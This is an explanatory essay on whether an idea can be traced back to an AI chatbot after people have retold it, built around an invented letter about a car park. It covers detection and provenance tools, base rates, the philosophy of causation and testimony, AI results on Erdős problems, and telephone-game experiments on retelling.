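# Tracing an idea back to an AI system after people have retold it

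## What would it take to trace an idea to an AI system?

Tracing an idea to an AI system means showing that a person's claim or argument came from the output of a program such as ChatGPT, even if none of the program's wording is left. The question grew out of the narrower problem of telling machine-written text from human text, which starts from the words on the page. But if one person reads an argument and repeats it from memory, and a listener then repeats it to someone else, a search for the original sentences may find nothing.

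People want to trace ideas to AI systems for different reasons, and they need different things from a trace. Researchers who study influence want to know how much of a public argument began in chatbots' answers. Because they work with totals, they can tolerate mistakes about individual people if they know how often those mistakes happen. Investigators of propaganda need to connect a talking point with whoever had a model produce it. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) lists fake news and misinformation among the misuses it gives as reasons for detection. Authors may want credit for their ideas. A writer who finds her own comparison in a stranger's letter, for example, might wonder whether it came from her book through a chatbot. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) cites a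 definition of plagiarism that covers ideas and results as well as words.

### The car-park letter

The following case and its figures are invented. A town council plans a new car park, and a resident asks a chatbot for arguments against it. The answer is 200 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words in which a model writes), or roughly 150 words. It includes the common claim that car parks attract traffic, a rarer figure of 2.7 extra car trips a day for every new space, and a comparison of the plan to getting rid of pigeons by putting out a bigger bird table. The rest is a sentence about buses and a warning that the effect varies from town to town.

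The next evening she tells a friend about it over dinner. The friend writes to the newspaper, and one passage of her letter, about 45 tokens long, runs:

> A new car park will only pull more cars into the town centre. I am told each space means nearly three extra trips a day. You don't get rid of pigeons by putting out a bigger bird table.

This version leaves out the buses, the warning and the figure's decimal, and "I am told" is the only sign that the argument had a source. The friend never saw the chatbot's answer and may not know that there was one.

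### How the answer came about

A language model, the program inside a chatbot, writes one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark; OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens of English at about 75 words. Ghosal and colleagues set out the loop formally. The model takes the prompt (the user's question) together with whatever it has already written, and computes a score $\ell_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary $V$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

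$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i)}{\sum_{v \in V} \exp(\ell_v)}$$

The program picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. As Raschka explains in *Autoregressive text generation*, it cannot pick a token before the previous one exists, so a 200-token answer takes 200 rounds. Systems often pick tokens partly at random, so the resident's neighbour could ask the same question and get the same claim in different words, or a version that doesn't mention pigeons.

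Whoever runs the model controls those picks and can store the result, while outsiders have only the text. This difference affects all four kinds of evidence that might connect the letter with the answer. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that the provider builds into the model's choice of individual tokens or, in a semantic watermark, its choice of what whole sentences mean. An output log is the provider's record of what its model wrote, which someone could search for an answer close in meaning to the letter. Style is evidence when measurable habits of language point to a particular writer or machine. A planted detail, or canary, is a distinctive item that someone puts into a text so that its later appearance reveals the source.

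*AEyeDE* (2026), a paper on detecting machine text, notes that watermarks depend on the cooperation of whoever generates the text. A log helps only if the provider kept it and will let someone search it. Much of the appeal of analyzing style is that anyone can do it without permission.

### Paraphrase and retelling

Gohsen and colleagues found no agreed definition of "paraphrase" in the literature and sorted what people call paraphrasing into 25 tasks, some of which require exactly the same meaning and others only a similar one. For tracing, the difference between a paraphrase and a retelling matters more. A paraphrase rewords a passage and keeps roughly its whole content and length. A retelling restates the passage from memory and may shorten, reorder, drop or add content. If the resident had pasted the answer into a second program and asked for it in other words, she would have got a paraphrase.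 Her friend got a retelling, and the newspaper got a retelling of that.

In *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (Breithaupt, Li and colleagues, 2018), people read short stories and retyped them from memory in their own words, and each version went to the next person. The first retelling cut the length by 55.2% on average. After the third, the stories had lost more than 77% of their length and kept 23.5% of their details. The car-park argument has shrunk by about as much, from 200 tokens to 45.

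People change a story's content as well as its length when they retell it. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) gave people and an early version of ChatGPT the same instructions. ChatGPT condensed each story in its first retelling and changed little after that, while 55–60% of the words and concepts were new at every human retelling. One of the stories concerns a lonely man whose neighbours make excuses to escape his talk about politics. In ChatGPT's third version, the neighbours still decline to chat. After three human retellings, the neighbours are gone and the man quarrels with his wife about politics. Both experiments used stories retold moments after reading, so they are at best a rough guide to how somebody would retell an argument they heard last week.

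Most tests of tracing methods use machines to reword the text. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) lists human-written paraphrases among its tasks for future work. *The Erosion of LLM Signatures* (2025) describes a harsher test, in which research ideas go through five stages of prompted summary and paraphrase. Summaries drop details, as people do when they retell an idea, but nobody in that chain misremembered anything or had their own view of the subject. A method that passes can handle machine rewriting of a text, but it is still unknown whether it could trace an idea that people have retold in conversation.

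A retelling may share few words with its possible source, so comparing them requires a measure of meaning. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, and OpenAI describes the distance between two embeddings as a measure of how related the texts are. A common score is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

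In *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026), AI models reduced documents to outlines and then reworded the outlines. The reworded outlines scored 0.93 for similarity to the original outlines and 0.76 for similarity to the full documents, compared with 0.39 and 0.26 for unrelated pairs. Rewording seems to have lost little and condensing rather more, though AI models did both. A high score also doesn't show that one text came from the other. If a man who has never used a chatbot writes a letter arguing that car parks attract traffic, it will still score high against a chatbot's answer that makes the same argument.

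### A text, an exposure, a belief

The friend wrote every word of the letter herself, so a perfect detector of machine text would correctly classify it as human writing. The trace would then stop without revealing that the idea came from an AI system.

She was also exposed to the AI's output, which means that she met it directly or through other people, in her case through the resident. It is harder to tell whether she holds her belief because of that exposure, since she may have opposed the car park for years and taken only the point about pigeons. A text can also come from an AI when the beliefs in it do not, as when a man has a chatbot write up opinions he already held.

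*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, describes a similar series of increasingly strong claims: that a text statistically resembles machine output, that it came from an AI, and that a particular person did a particular thing. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a detector's score provides evidence for at most the first one or two.

Rajendhran and colleagues describe an August 2026 newspaper dispute over this difference. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI prose, labelled a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller responded that of course he had used AI. The paper's opinion editor replied that what matters is whether a piece reflects the author's original argument, which no prose detector can determine.

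IdeaLens, an attempt to answer the editor's question, is a classifier trained on outlines of a million web documents. The outlines left out most of the original wording, so the classifier had to rely on content. For one test, 17 graduate students and faculty members in computer science wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated stories whose text they never saw. IdeaLens flagged the ideas in 68% of these stories as AI-generated (95% confidence interval 54–79%), while Pangram flagged 8% of the stories. So some trace of an AI system's choices of content can remain detectable even when people have written all the text.

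This is one of the most encouraging results for tracing ideas, but it is easy to overstate. The writers worked from a written outline, which preserves ideas better than memory does. The tool is also weaker on short texts, and it was trained on documents of at least 500 words, so 45 tokens is very short by comparison. A flag means only that the ideas resemble those AI systems produce. It doesn't identify a system or show that the writer ever saw one's output, since someone who thought up a bland plot unaided could get the same flag.

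### Flags, thresholds and innocent texts

Tests of this kind produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the test flags a text. IdeaLens gave the ideas in the op-ed a score of 98.3% against a threshold of 86.3%, though its makers add that this is a prediction and not direct evidence of how Druckenmiller worked. Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate, which is the share of texts from the source that the method flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of texts from elsewhere that it flags.

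Suppose newspapers across a country receive 100,000 letters about parking, and 100 of them contain an argument that came from a particular chatbot. The rates below are made up, but the same arithmetic works for other rates.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
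| Middle | 80% | 1% | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 10 | 83% |

Even a false positive rate of 1% produces 999 wrong flags among the 99,900 innocent letters, far more than the 80 correct ones. Only the high threshold produces flags reliable enough to act on, and it misses half of the letters it should catch.

Schnell gives a classroom example in which an AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The detector flags 590 essays, and 95 of those flags are correct. If an AI had written half the essays, 95% of the flags would be correct. The share of AI-written texts among those tested is called the base rate, and people tend to ignore it. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) recommends using counts instead of percentages, a known remedy.

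A detector's false positive rate depends on whose texts it is tested on. Schnell cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 essays by people writing English as a second language. Those detectors are now old, but *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) also reports false positive rates above its 1% target. The errors were concentrated on particular websites, possibly because page templates triggered the detector. Rajendhran and colleagues also aimed for 1%, but measured 0.01% on 10,000 web documents from before ChatGPT.

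Old texts make a good check because a chatbot that did not yet exist cannot have influenced them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) describes the same check on application essays from before ChatGPT's release. The detectors did well, but less so when "mixed" verdicts counted as AI. All of these figures concern whole documents, and none measures how often a method wrongly links a retold idea to a chatbot. The same check would work for that too, since a tracing method that attributes a 2015 letter about parking to a chatbot must be wrong.

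No threshold can remove the errors altogether if people and machines produce the same texts. For two equally likely sources, Schnell gives the smallest average error that any detector could reach:

$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_A)\right]$$

$P_H$ and $P_A$ are the probabilities with which the human and the AI source produce each possible text. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources are identical, so the detector can only guess, and 1 when no text could come from both. A detector can be more accurate when it has more texts from the same source. Ghosal and colleagues report that the number of texts needed for a given accuracy grows with $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the total variation distance for a single text, so halving the distance quadruples the number needed. The newspaper has only one letter. Many people in the town could have written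 its first sentence, and the bird table may be the only thing in it that few people would have written anyway.

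## When does a belief count as coming from an AI system?

Even if an investigator could prove that the idea about the pigeons reached the newspaper through the chatbot, "the idea came from an AI" could mean three things. It might mean only that the letter-writer was exposed to the AI's output. It might mean that her belief depends on that exposure, so that without it she would not hold the belief, or not in this form. Or it might mean that the idea originated with the AI system, which composed it rather than passing it on from its sources.

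Exposure, dependence and origination don't always occur together. If the friend already opposed the car park, she was exposed to the AI's argument, but her opposition doesn't depend on it. If the chatbot took its argument from a transport economist, the resident's belief may depend on the AI even though the AI didn't originate the argument. A chatbot can also compose a new argument for a single reader, who forgets it by morning.

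Exposure, dependence and origination also need different evidence. A record can establish exposure, for example the resident's dated chat history together with somebody's account of the dinner. People's own word is weaker evidence because they often misremember where they got an idea. To establish dependence, researchers must compare what the friend believes with what she would have believed if the dinner had gone differently, which nobody observed. Her old letters would help. With a large group, researchers can show a chatbot's answer to a random half and compare the halves afterwards. If 30% of the readers and 20% of the others end up opposing car parks, the answer made a net difference of ten people in every hundred, but the experiment can't show whose views it changed. Establishing origination requires a search of everything the model could have drawn on, including its training data,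 and there is so much of this material that failing to find an earlier source proves little.

### "She would not believe it otherwise"

The obvious test for dependence is whether the person would still hold the belief without the exposure. This counterfactual test works in simple cases but fails in some quite ordinary ones.

Suppose the resident reads the chatbot's answer on Tuesday and believes it. Her sister, who knows the same argument from the radio, was going to phone on Wednesday and would have convinced her. The resident would have held the belief by Thursday even without the chatbot, so under the test her belief does not depend on it. But she actually got the belief from the chatbot, and her sister never made the argument to her. Philosophers call this preemption, in which one cause produces an effect before another cause that would have produced it can act.

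It helps a little to ask whether she would have held the belief at the same time and in the same form without the AI system. She would not yet have believed it on Tuesday night, and her sister's version didn't mention pigeons. But almost anything affects exactly when and how a person comes to believe something. A test strict enough to include every real cause will also include the late bus that delayed her evening at the computer.

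If the resident reads the chatbot's answer and a campaign leaflet on the same evening, and either would have persuaded her, the test wrongly implies that neither caused her belief, because she would have formed it without either one. This is called overdetermination, and legal theorists know it from the case of two fires that merge and burn down a house when each would have been enough. They address this by counting something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The chatbot's answer and the resident's readiness to trust it form such a set, as do the leaflet and her readiness to trust that, so both the answer and the leaflet count as causes. The sister's call doesn't count, because it never happened and so isn't an actual condition.

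The drawback of this repair is that a belief can now have more than one source. The belief in this example came from both the AI and the leaflet. Those sources may not even be separate, because the campaigners could have used a chatbot to write the leaflet.

The remaining awkward case is one where the AI only strengthens a belief. Before asking, the resident thought it 60% likely that the car park would bring more traffic, and afterwards 90% (these numbers are invented too). She thought it more likely than not all along, so on a yes-or-no test nothing depends on the AI. But at 60% she might have kept quiet, and at 90% she brought it up at dinner. It makes more sense to measure the change in her confidence $c$:

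$$\Delta = c_{\text{with}} - c_{\text{without}} = 0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$$

The AI turned her into a believer if belief requires a confidence of at least 0.8, but she already was one if it requires only 0.5.

The right test depends on why someone is asking. A researcher who studies influence wants to know what difference the AI made, so the sister's undelivered phone call matters. If everyone would have heard the argument within a day anyway, the AI changed very little. A writer who wants credit for the bird table comparison cares about the path it actually took, even if it could have taken another.

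### Belief offloading

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, try to define dependence on AI in particular. They begin with cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to do mental work, such as storing passwords on a computer. Belief offloading means using outside resources, deliberately or not, to form, maintain, retrieve or revise a belief. Unlike a stored password, a belief guides what a person does, and she has to answer for it.

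Their formal definition concerns a person S, an external system O and a proposition p, which is a single claim that can be true or false. An interaction counts as belief offloading if and only if it meets three conditions. First, O's output must be a non-trivial causal factor in S's commitment to p. Second, she must then endorse p, reason with it or act on it. Third, her reasoning and actions must stay in line with that output after the interaction ends.

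In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with its customers, although their own beliefs might have led them to the cheaper ALDI. If the chatbot had listed distances and prices and the newcomer had then picked ALDI, they would have offloaded only the search.

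The "non-trivial causal factor" condition is looser than the counterfactual test and handles both the sister and the leaflet cases well. But Guingrich and colleagues explain the condition by adding that the system frames p in a way S "would not have independently produced". That rules out a resident who would have worked out the argument herself by Thursday, so part of the preemption problem comes back. They are also inconsistent about persistence, requiring it in their definition but allowing in their discussion that the first two conditions may be enough.

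The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its biggest limitation for tracing is that the conditions apply only to a person who interacts with the system, so they cover the resident but not her friend, who has never opened the chatbot. The paper lists the spread of such beliefs from person to person as an open question, so the definition does not yet cover human retelling.

### Can a speaker pass on what she doesn't know?

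The friend believes the argument because somebody told it to her. Philosophers call this kind of source testimony, and they disagree about whether a speaker can only transmit knowledge or can also generate it. On the transmission view, a hearer can know something from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it.

Jennifer Lackey attacks this view in *Learning from Words* (2008). Her best-known counterexample, which Carter and Nickel quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*, involves Stella, a devout creationist who teaches nine-year-olds. Stella thinks her duty is to teach what the evidence supports, so she consults reliable books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, and so on the usual view she doesn't know it, but the children seem to learn it from her. Lackey holds that the reliability of the speaker's words matters,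 not the speaker's beliefs.

Faulkner (2009), in *Review, Lackey, "Learning from Words"*, replies that the case conflates two kinds of source. Stella is the source of the children's belief, but the source of their knowledge is whoever further up the chain knew about human evolution, and Stella merely connects them to that person. This distinction is useful for tracing. If a traffic engineer once measured 2.7 extra trips a day, the resident may have got her belief from the chatbot, but it amounts to knowledge because of the engineer.

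Faulkner's reply requires that somebody in the chain knows. Carter and Nickel try to build a chain in which nobody does. In a first attempt, a creationist researcher finds fossils and shows her report only to Stella. One objection is that any science textbook already supports the same claim, so Stella still has a knowledgeable source. Their improved case therefore uses a new discovery. Three religious physicists expect to show that a certain particle does not exist. One of them observes it and submits a paper, and the other two repeat the experiment and recommend publication. None of them believes the result, because it contradicts their faith. Stella reads the paper and teaches the result. If her pupils now know that the particle exists, they learned it through a chain of people who did not know it themselves.

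Zimmerman (2008), in a review also titled *Learning from Words*, accepts that people can learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says, but doubts that her state of mind is irrelevant. If the children found out why Stella rejects evolution, some of them might reject it too. He takes this as a sign that they had been relying on assumptions about her beliefs.

A language model may not have any beliefs for a listener to make assumptions about. If Lackey is right, that alone doesn't disqualify it, and the question is how reliable its output is on the subject at hand. Faulkner would presumably treat it like Bertha, another of Lackey's characters. Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her mistake one animal for another, and surgery has made her misreport her mistakes so that her statements are always true. Faulkner says that people could learn from Bertha as they learn from a thermometer,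 but that this isn't testimony in the sense he cares about.

Work on AI divides along similar lines. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) discusses the argument that chatbots cannot assert anything because assertion requires belief and intention. One reply is to call their output "quasi-assertion" and ask what difference that makes to the listener, since an airport announcement seems to inform passengers equally well whether an employee or a computer produces it. *The Testimony Gap* (2025) holds that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) holds that a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing".

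Tracing the resident's belief to the chatbot doesn't require settling whether the chatbot's answer is testimony. The answer can cause her belief either way, just as a broken thermometer can cause a belief about the weather. The philosophical dispute affects whether she has good grounds for the belief and who should be held responsible if it is false.

### When the model is passing on somebody else's idea

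*The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a scholar who asks ChatGPT for help with an essay and gets back a fluent paragraph. The paragraph closely follows the ideas in an obscure, fictional paper, "Smith (1975)", which the scholar has never read and the model doesn't mention. The scholar has acted in good faith, but Smith gets no credit for her work.

Earp and colleagues distinguish three ways Smith's ideas could have reached the model's output. The user may have supplied her article in the prompt. The system may have fetched it from the web or a database, in which case a citation is at least possible. Or the ideas may come from the model's training data, and then neither the user nor the model may be able to identify the source. It is also possible that the model would have produced the same paragraph without her work. This is more plausible for an obscure article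 than for a well-known paper in a small field, and far more plausible than for the Bible.

Disclosing the use of AI doesn't solve this, because readers learn that the scholar didn't think of the idea but not that it came from Smith. They also lose the debate that followed her paper. If another scholar found a subtle error in the paper in 1978, someone will have to find it again. A senior colleague who read Smith decades ago and has forgotten her can cause the same problems by passing on her idea.

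With an open model, anyone can at least search for Smith. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that compares an answer from OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open language model, with everything the institute trained it on. For the largest version that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool finds every stretch of the answer that also appears word for word in the training data and cannot be extended without losing the match. Most such stretches are dull, so it ranks them by how unusual their tokens are:

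$$P(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is how common the token $t$ is in the training data. A long stretch $s$ with rare tokens has a small $P(s)$. The tool keeps the stretches with the smallest values, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, so it would keep ten for the car-park answer. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and sorts them by relevance. The whole process takes about four and a half seconds. In one demonstration, a line from a story in the style of Tolkien appeared word for word in Hobbit fan fiction.

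Liu and colleagues warn readers not to assume that a retrieved document influenced the answer. The Hobbit line could have come from any of a thousand similar pages, or from none in particular. It is just as easy to overlook a real source, since an idea can come from a document without sharing a phrase with it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports tests of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Renaming is a light form of paraphrase. If a model absorbed Smith's argument and put it in fresh words, this kind of search would miss the connection entirely, as it would if a person retold the argument.

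A belief that an AI system expresses sometimes comes from a part of its training that people forget about. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced chatbots' stock denial that they are conscious. The denial was almost absent from the huge body of text the models learned from first, but common in the small, carefully chosen set of example dialogues used later. A user who takes the denial for the model's own conclusion may be reading something its developers selected.

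### Erdős problems and Go moves

A real version of the Smith case occurred in mathematics. Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website as solved, or as open if he doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. As Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* recounts, the model had found existing solutions in the literature. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately describes the achievement as locating published solutions.

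That was a mistake about what the model had done. Problem 333 was harder to judge because the model did write a proof. Kevin Barreto, a student, posted it on Christmas morning 2025 and said he believed this was the first Erdős problem that an AI had solved on its own before any human. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

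In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 Erdős problems marked open. Aletheia correctly answered 13 of them as Erdős had meant them, but eight of those 13 already had published solutions. For five of the eight, Aletheia had identified the published solution. For the other three, it had produced a proof, and human checkers later found an earlier one. The team found no sign in the logs of Aletheia's reasoning that it had taken those three proofs directly from the published ones. They couldn't rule out that the model had absorbed the published proofs in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

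Checking the literature took them longer than checking the mathematics, and it cut the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five. A passing remark in a 1981 paper answers one of the problems, though its authors don't seem to have noticed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives wider figures from a community register, through June 2026. The register lists 57 problems on which an AI worked largely alone and nobody has found comparable literature, and another 24 for which somebody later found some. So for roughly three in ten of these problems, a claim of novelty would have been premature. The register is selective and includes partial and incorrect results, so this is not an error rate for AI mathematics in general.

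These searches come closer to tracing ideas than OLMoTrace does, because mathematicians can recognize the same argument in different words and notation. But the mathematicians had the unusual advantage of working with exact claims that experts had written down and nobody had retold from memory.

An earlier proof shows that the AI wasn't first, but the AI may still have composed its own proof without drawing on the old one. Even when there is no earlier proof, parts of the idea may not be new. GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728 in January 2026, and *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a practised searcher found no previous solution, but grants that one might exist. Yet Barreto, who helped to obtain the result, stresses in the paper by Feng and colleagues that the argument closely follows earlier human work. OpenAI's result of May 2026 on the unit distance problem, a question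 about points in a plane, has a better claim to being new. Quanta Magazine reports that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before.

Go provides a clearer case. In 2017 DeepMind trained a program called AlphaGo Zero by giving it the rules and letting it play against itself, without any human games. It rediscovered corner sequences that people had played for generations. The program originated these sequences even though they weren't new, because it had no record of them to pass on. It also came to favour an early invasion of the corner at what players call the 3-3 point, which teachers had long advised against. Professionals took up the early invasion after they saw AlphaGo programs play it. They had always known the move was possible, but they got from the programs the idea that it is good so early in the game. This idea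 is easier to trace than most that people get from chatbots, because dated game records show when professional practice changed and a move stays the same when one player shows it to another.

### Back to the car-park letter

The friend was exposed secondhand to the chatbot's output for everything in the letter that came up at dinner. Dependence has to be judged separately for each claim. She could have picked up almost anywhere the idea that car parks attract traffic, and if she already believed it, the dinner at most made her surer. But "I am told" suggests that she has no other source for the figure, so she probably wouldn't be writing "nearly three extra trips" if the resident had never asked the chatbot. Her mention of the pigeons almost certainly depends on the chatbot too, at least as a way of putting the point.

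The chatbot is very unlikely to have invented the claim about traffic. The 2.7 may come from a study, in which case the chatbot relayed it. If the chatbot made the number up, the figure is the clearest case of AI origination in the letter. The bird table comparison could be the chatbot's own or could come from a book, which a word-for-word search would find only if the chatbot had kept the book's phrasing. Until someone finds such a book, the evidence shows at most that the comparison reached the friend through a chatbot, which may not have been the first to make it.

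## What is left of an AI's answer after people retell it?

The chatbot's answer about the car park passed through two people before it reached the newspaper, and a tracing method can only work with what they kept. Psychologists have studied this kind of retelling since at least 1932, when Frederic Bartlett's book *Remembering* popularized an experiment called serial reproduction. One person reads a text and retells it from memory, the next reads only that retelling and retells it in turn, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Researchers keep a record of every version, so they can see who changed what.

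As Breithaupt and colleagues recount, Bartlett gave English participants "The War of the Ghosts", a story from a culture they didn't know. When retelling it, they shortened it, made its events follow more sensibly and replaced strange elements with familiar ones. One participant turned the ghosts into a tribe called "ghosts". Once the story had settled into a conventional form, later retellers changed it very little.

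This is discouraging for tracing, because the ghosts would identify the story better than almost anything else in it, and a reteller explained them away. In a chain like this, the story drifts towards what the retellers would have expected to hear, so an investigator learns more about them and less about the source from the last version.

### The same stories, retold by people and by ChatGPT

Bartlett's participants were adapting a foreign story, and perhaps it stopped changing much because little foreign material was left to remove. People seem to keep changing everyday stories. Breithaupt and colleagues' 2024 comparison of people and ChatGPT used 116 short stories by online participants, all happy or sad to some degree. Another 348 people retold these in chains of three. Each had to read a story for at least 40 seconds and then, on a new page, retell it in their own words for somebody else.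 ChatGPT got the same stories and instructions, with a separate account for each step so that it had no access to earlier versions.

The team counted synsets, which are groups of words that share a meaning, to find that 55–60% of the concepts were new at every human retelling. Replacing "sick" with "ill" keeps the same synset, so synonyms don't inflate the figure. The pattern was similar when the team counted broader categories, such as "fruit" for "apple".

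A rough calculation shows what this could do to a trace. Suppose each retelling replaces a share $c$ of the concepts and is equally likely to replace any of them. The share of the $n$th retelling that goes back to the original is then

$$f_n = (1 - c)^n$$

With $c$ between 0.55 and 0.60, that leaves 16–20% after two retellings, as in the chain from the chatbot to the newspaper, and 6–9% after three. The true share is probably higher, because people don't replace concepts at random. For example, the sick husband, the busy wife and the grandson are all still in the final version of the story about the lonely man and his neighbours.

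The quarrel that takes over that story seems to have begun as a misunderstanding. The first reteller wrote a garbled sentence that left unclear whether the husband or the wife cares about politics. The second apparently tried to make sense of it and had the couple arguing about their political beliefs, and the third kept the argument. Someone trying to find the source from the last version alone would look for a story about an unhappy marriage.

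More than a thousand people rated the mood of the stories and retellings, and on average neither the human versions nor ChatGPT's became noticeably happier or sadder. In their earlier telephone-game experiment, with 21 variations on three basic stories, Breithaupt and colleagues similarly found that people accurately passed on how surprising a story was even when they got its facts wrong.

Retelling may affect news differently. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) discusses research by Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim in which news became more distorted and more negative as people retold it. But even if the mood stayed the same, it would be of little use to an investigator, because many letters about parking sound annoyed.

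ChatGPT's first retellings were shorter than the human ones, and its later ones mostly replaced words with synonyms. Ten rounds of machine retelling may therefore test a tracing method little more than one round does, whereas ten people retelling a text in turn would keep leaving things out and making things up. Machine paraphrase is an even weaker test, because a method can pass it without handling missing or invented points.

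A newer model told to imitate a forgetful person might make a harder test. Machines retelling a text also lose some details that would help trace it. *Lost Before Translation*, a study of chains in which AI systems pass information to one another, found that a narrative's central elements tend to persist while hedges, quotes and attributions disappear. But the texts in those chains also converged on moderate confidence and muted emotion, which probably would not happen when people retell something in conversation.

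### Numbers and warnings

The car-park answer is an argument with a figure in it, so experiments with news are a closer match than experiments with stories. In *Modeling Political Information Transmission as a Game of Telephone*, Carlson (2018) had 150 people read a *New York Times* article about the 2016 presidential candidates and write a message about it to people they discussed politics with. Another 150 people each read one of those messages and wrote their own, and a third group of 150 did the same with the second group's messages.

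The article had 1,659 words, and the first messages averaged 53. Coders counted 228 units of information in the article, meaning statements that each convey a single piece of information, and the first writers passed on only about 3% of them. Later messages shrank slowly, to 47 words and then 43, so nearly all of the loss happened at the first step. However, the article was a long list of candidates, and nobody had any incentive to be thorough. The chatbot's answer is only 150 words, so the resident would have much less to leave out.

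Precise details were among the first to disappear. The article named every candidate, but in Carlson's example chain, the first message has only "a handful" of Democrats and "a much larger number" of Republicans. Carlson's coders counted a distortion when, among other things, a number changed or disappeared, a "definitely" became a "probably", or a specific statement became a general one. First writers made 65.5 distortions on average, second writers 9, and third writers 8.2. These figures are rough because the two coders did not agree well on what to count, and they don't show how many distortions involved numbers.

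People mostly made the news vaguer, which makes it harder to trace because a vague statement fits more possible sources. Factual errors were less common. Carlson reports elsewhere in her dissertation that about 7% of people's summaries of news articles contained one.

Another of her experiments tested something close to tracing. In *Learning about politics from others gives you less information*, Carlson (2019) compared a government report on the US economy with news coverage of the report and with messages from people who had read a Reuters article about it. Using a method similar to plagiarism detection, she found that the news articles shared much more wording with the report than the messages did. A word search might therefore link a journalist's article to the report but miss a reader's message to a friend. Retelling also changed the slant. The report covered President Trump's first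 quarter in office, and after reading the same article, Republicans described the economy more positively than Democrats did.

Carlson then showed some people the Reuters article and others one of the messages. People who read the article became more pessimistic about the economy, while the messages didn't change their readers' opinions. So even if a chatbot's answer reaches someone through a friend, it may not change what she believes. It could reach a lot of people that way, however. In *Through the Grapevine*, Carlson estimates that about a third of Americans learn mainly from what their peers tell them, in conversation or on social media.

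The best evidence on warnings comes from spoken retellings. In *Lost in Transmission*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2024) ran experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some listened to forecasts about a city's house prices and a retailer's revenue, then recorded voice messages to pass them on. The researchers varied whether a forecast predicted a rise or a fall and how reliable it sounded, for example by having the speaker say "definitely" or "possibly". Others heard either an original recording or a retelling, then reported what they believed.

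A single retelling reduced the effect of a forecast's direction on listeners' beliefs about what it predicted by 34%, and the effect of its reliability by 91%. Nearly all the retellings mentioned the prediction, but only a third mentioned how reliable it was. As a result, people who heard the retellings were influenced as much by unreliable forecasts as by reliable ones, while people who heard the originals gave the unreliable ones about half as much weight.

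When Graeber and colleagues questioned the speakers afterwards, they remembered how reliable a forecast had sounded about as well as people who had just heard the original. On average, they thought this was as important to pass on as the prediction itself, but it hadn't come to mind while they were talking. When a prominent reminder stayed on the screen during the recording, speakers no longer lost more of the information about reliability than of the prediction. These results are for human retelling under favourable conditions. The information passed through only one speaker, who retold it minutes after listening and was paid for accuracy. Everyday conversation also has no on-screen reminder.

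### Can people say where they got an idea?

If the words have changed and half the points have gone, asking people where they got the idea may not reveal its source, because they can remember an idea without remembering where it came from. Psychologists call memory for where something came from "source memory". According to the source monitoring framework, the leading theory of how it works, people infer the source rather than reading it off a label stored with the memory. They use other things they remember, such as what the screen looked like, where they were, how they felt, or the effort of working the idea out. If those memories lack enough detail, they go by how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind.

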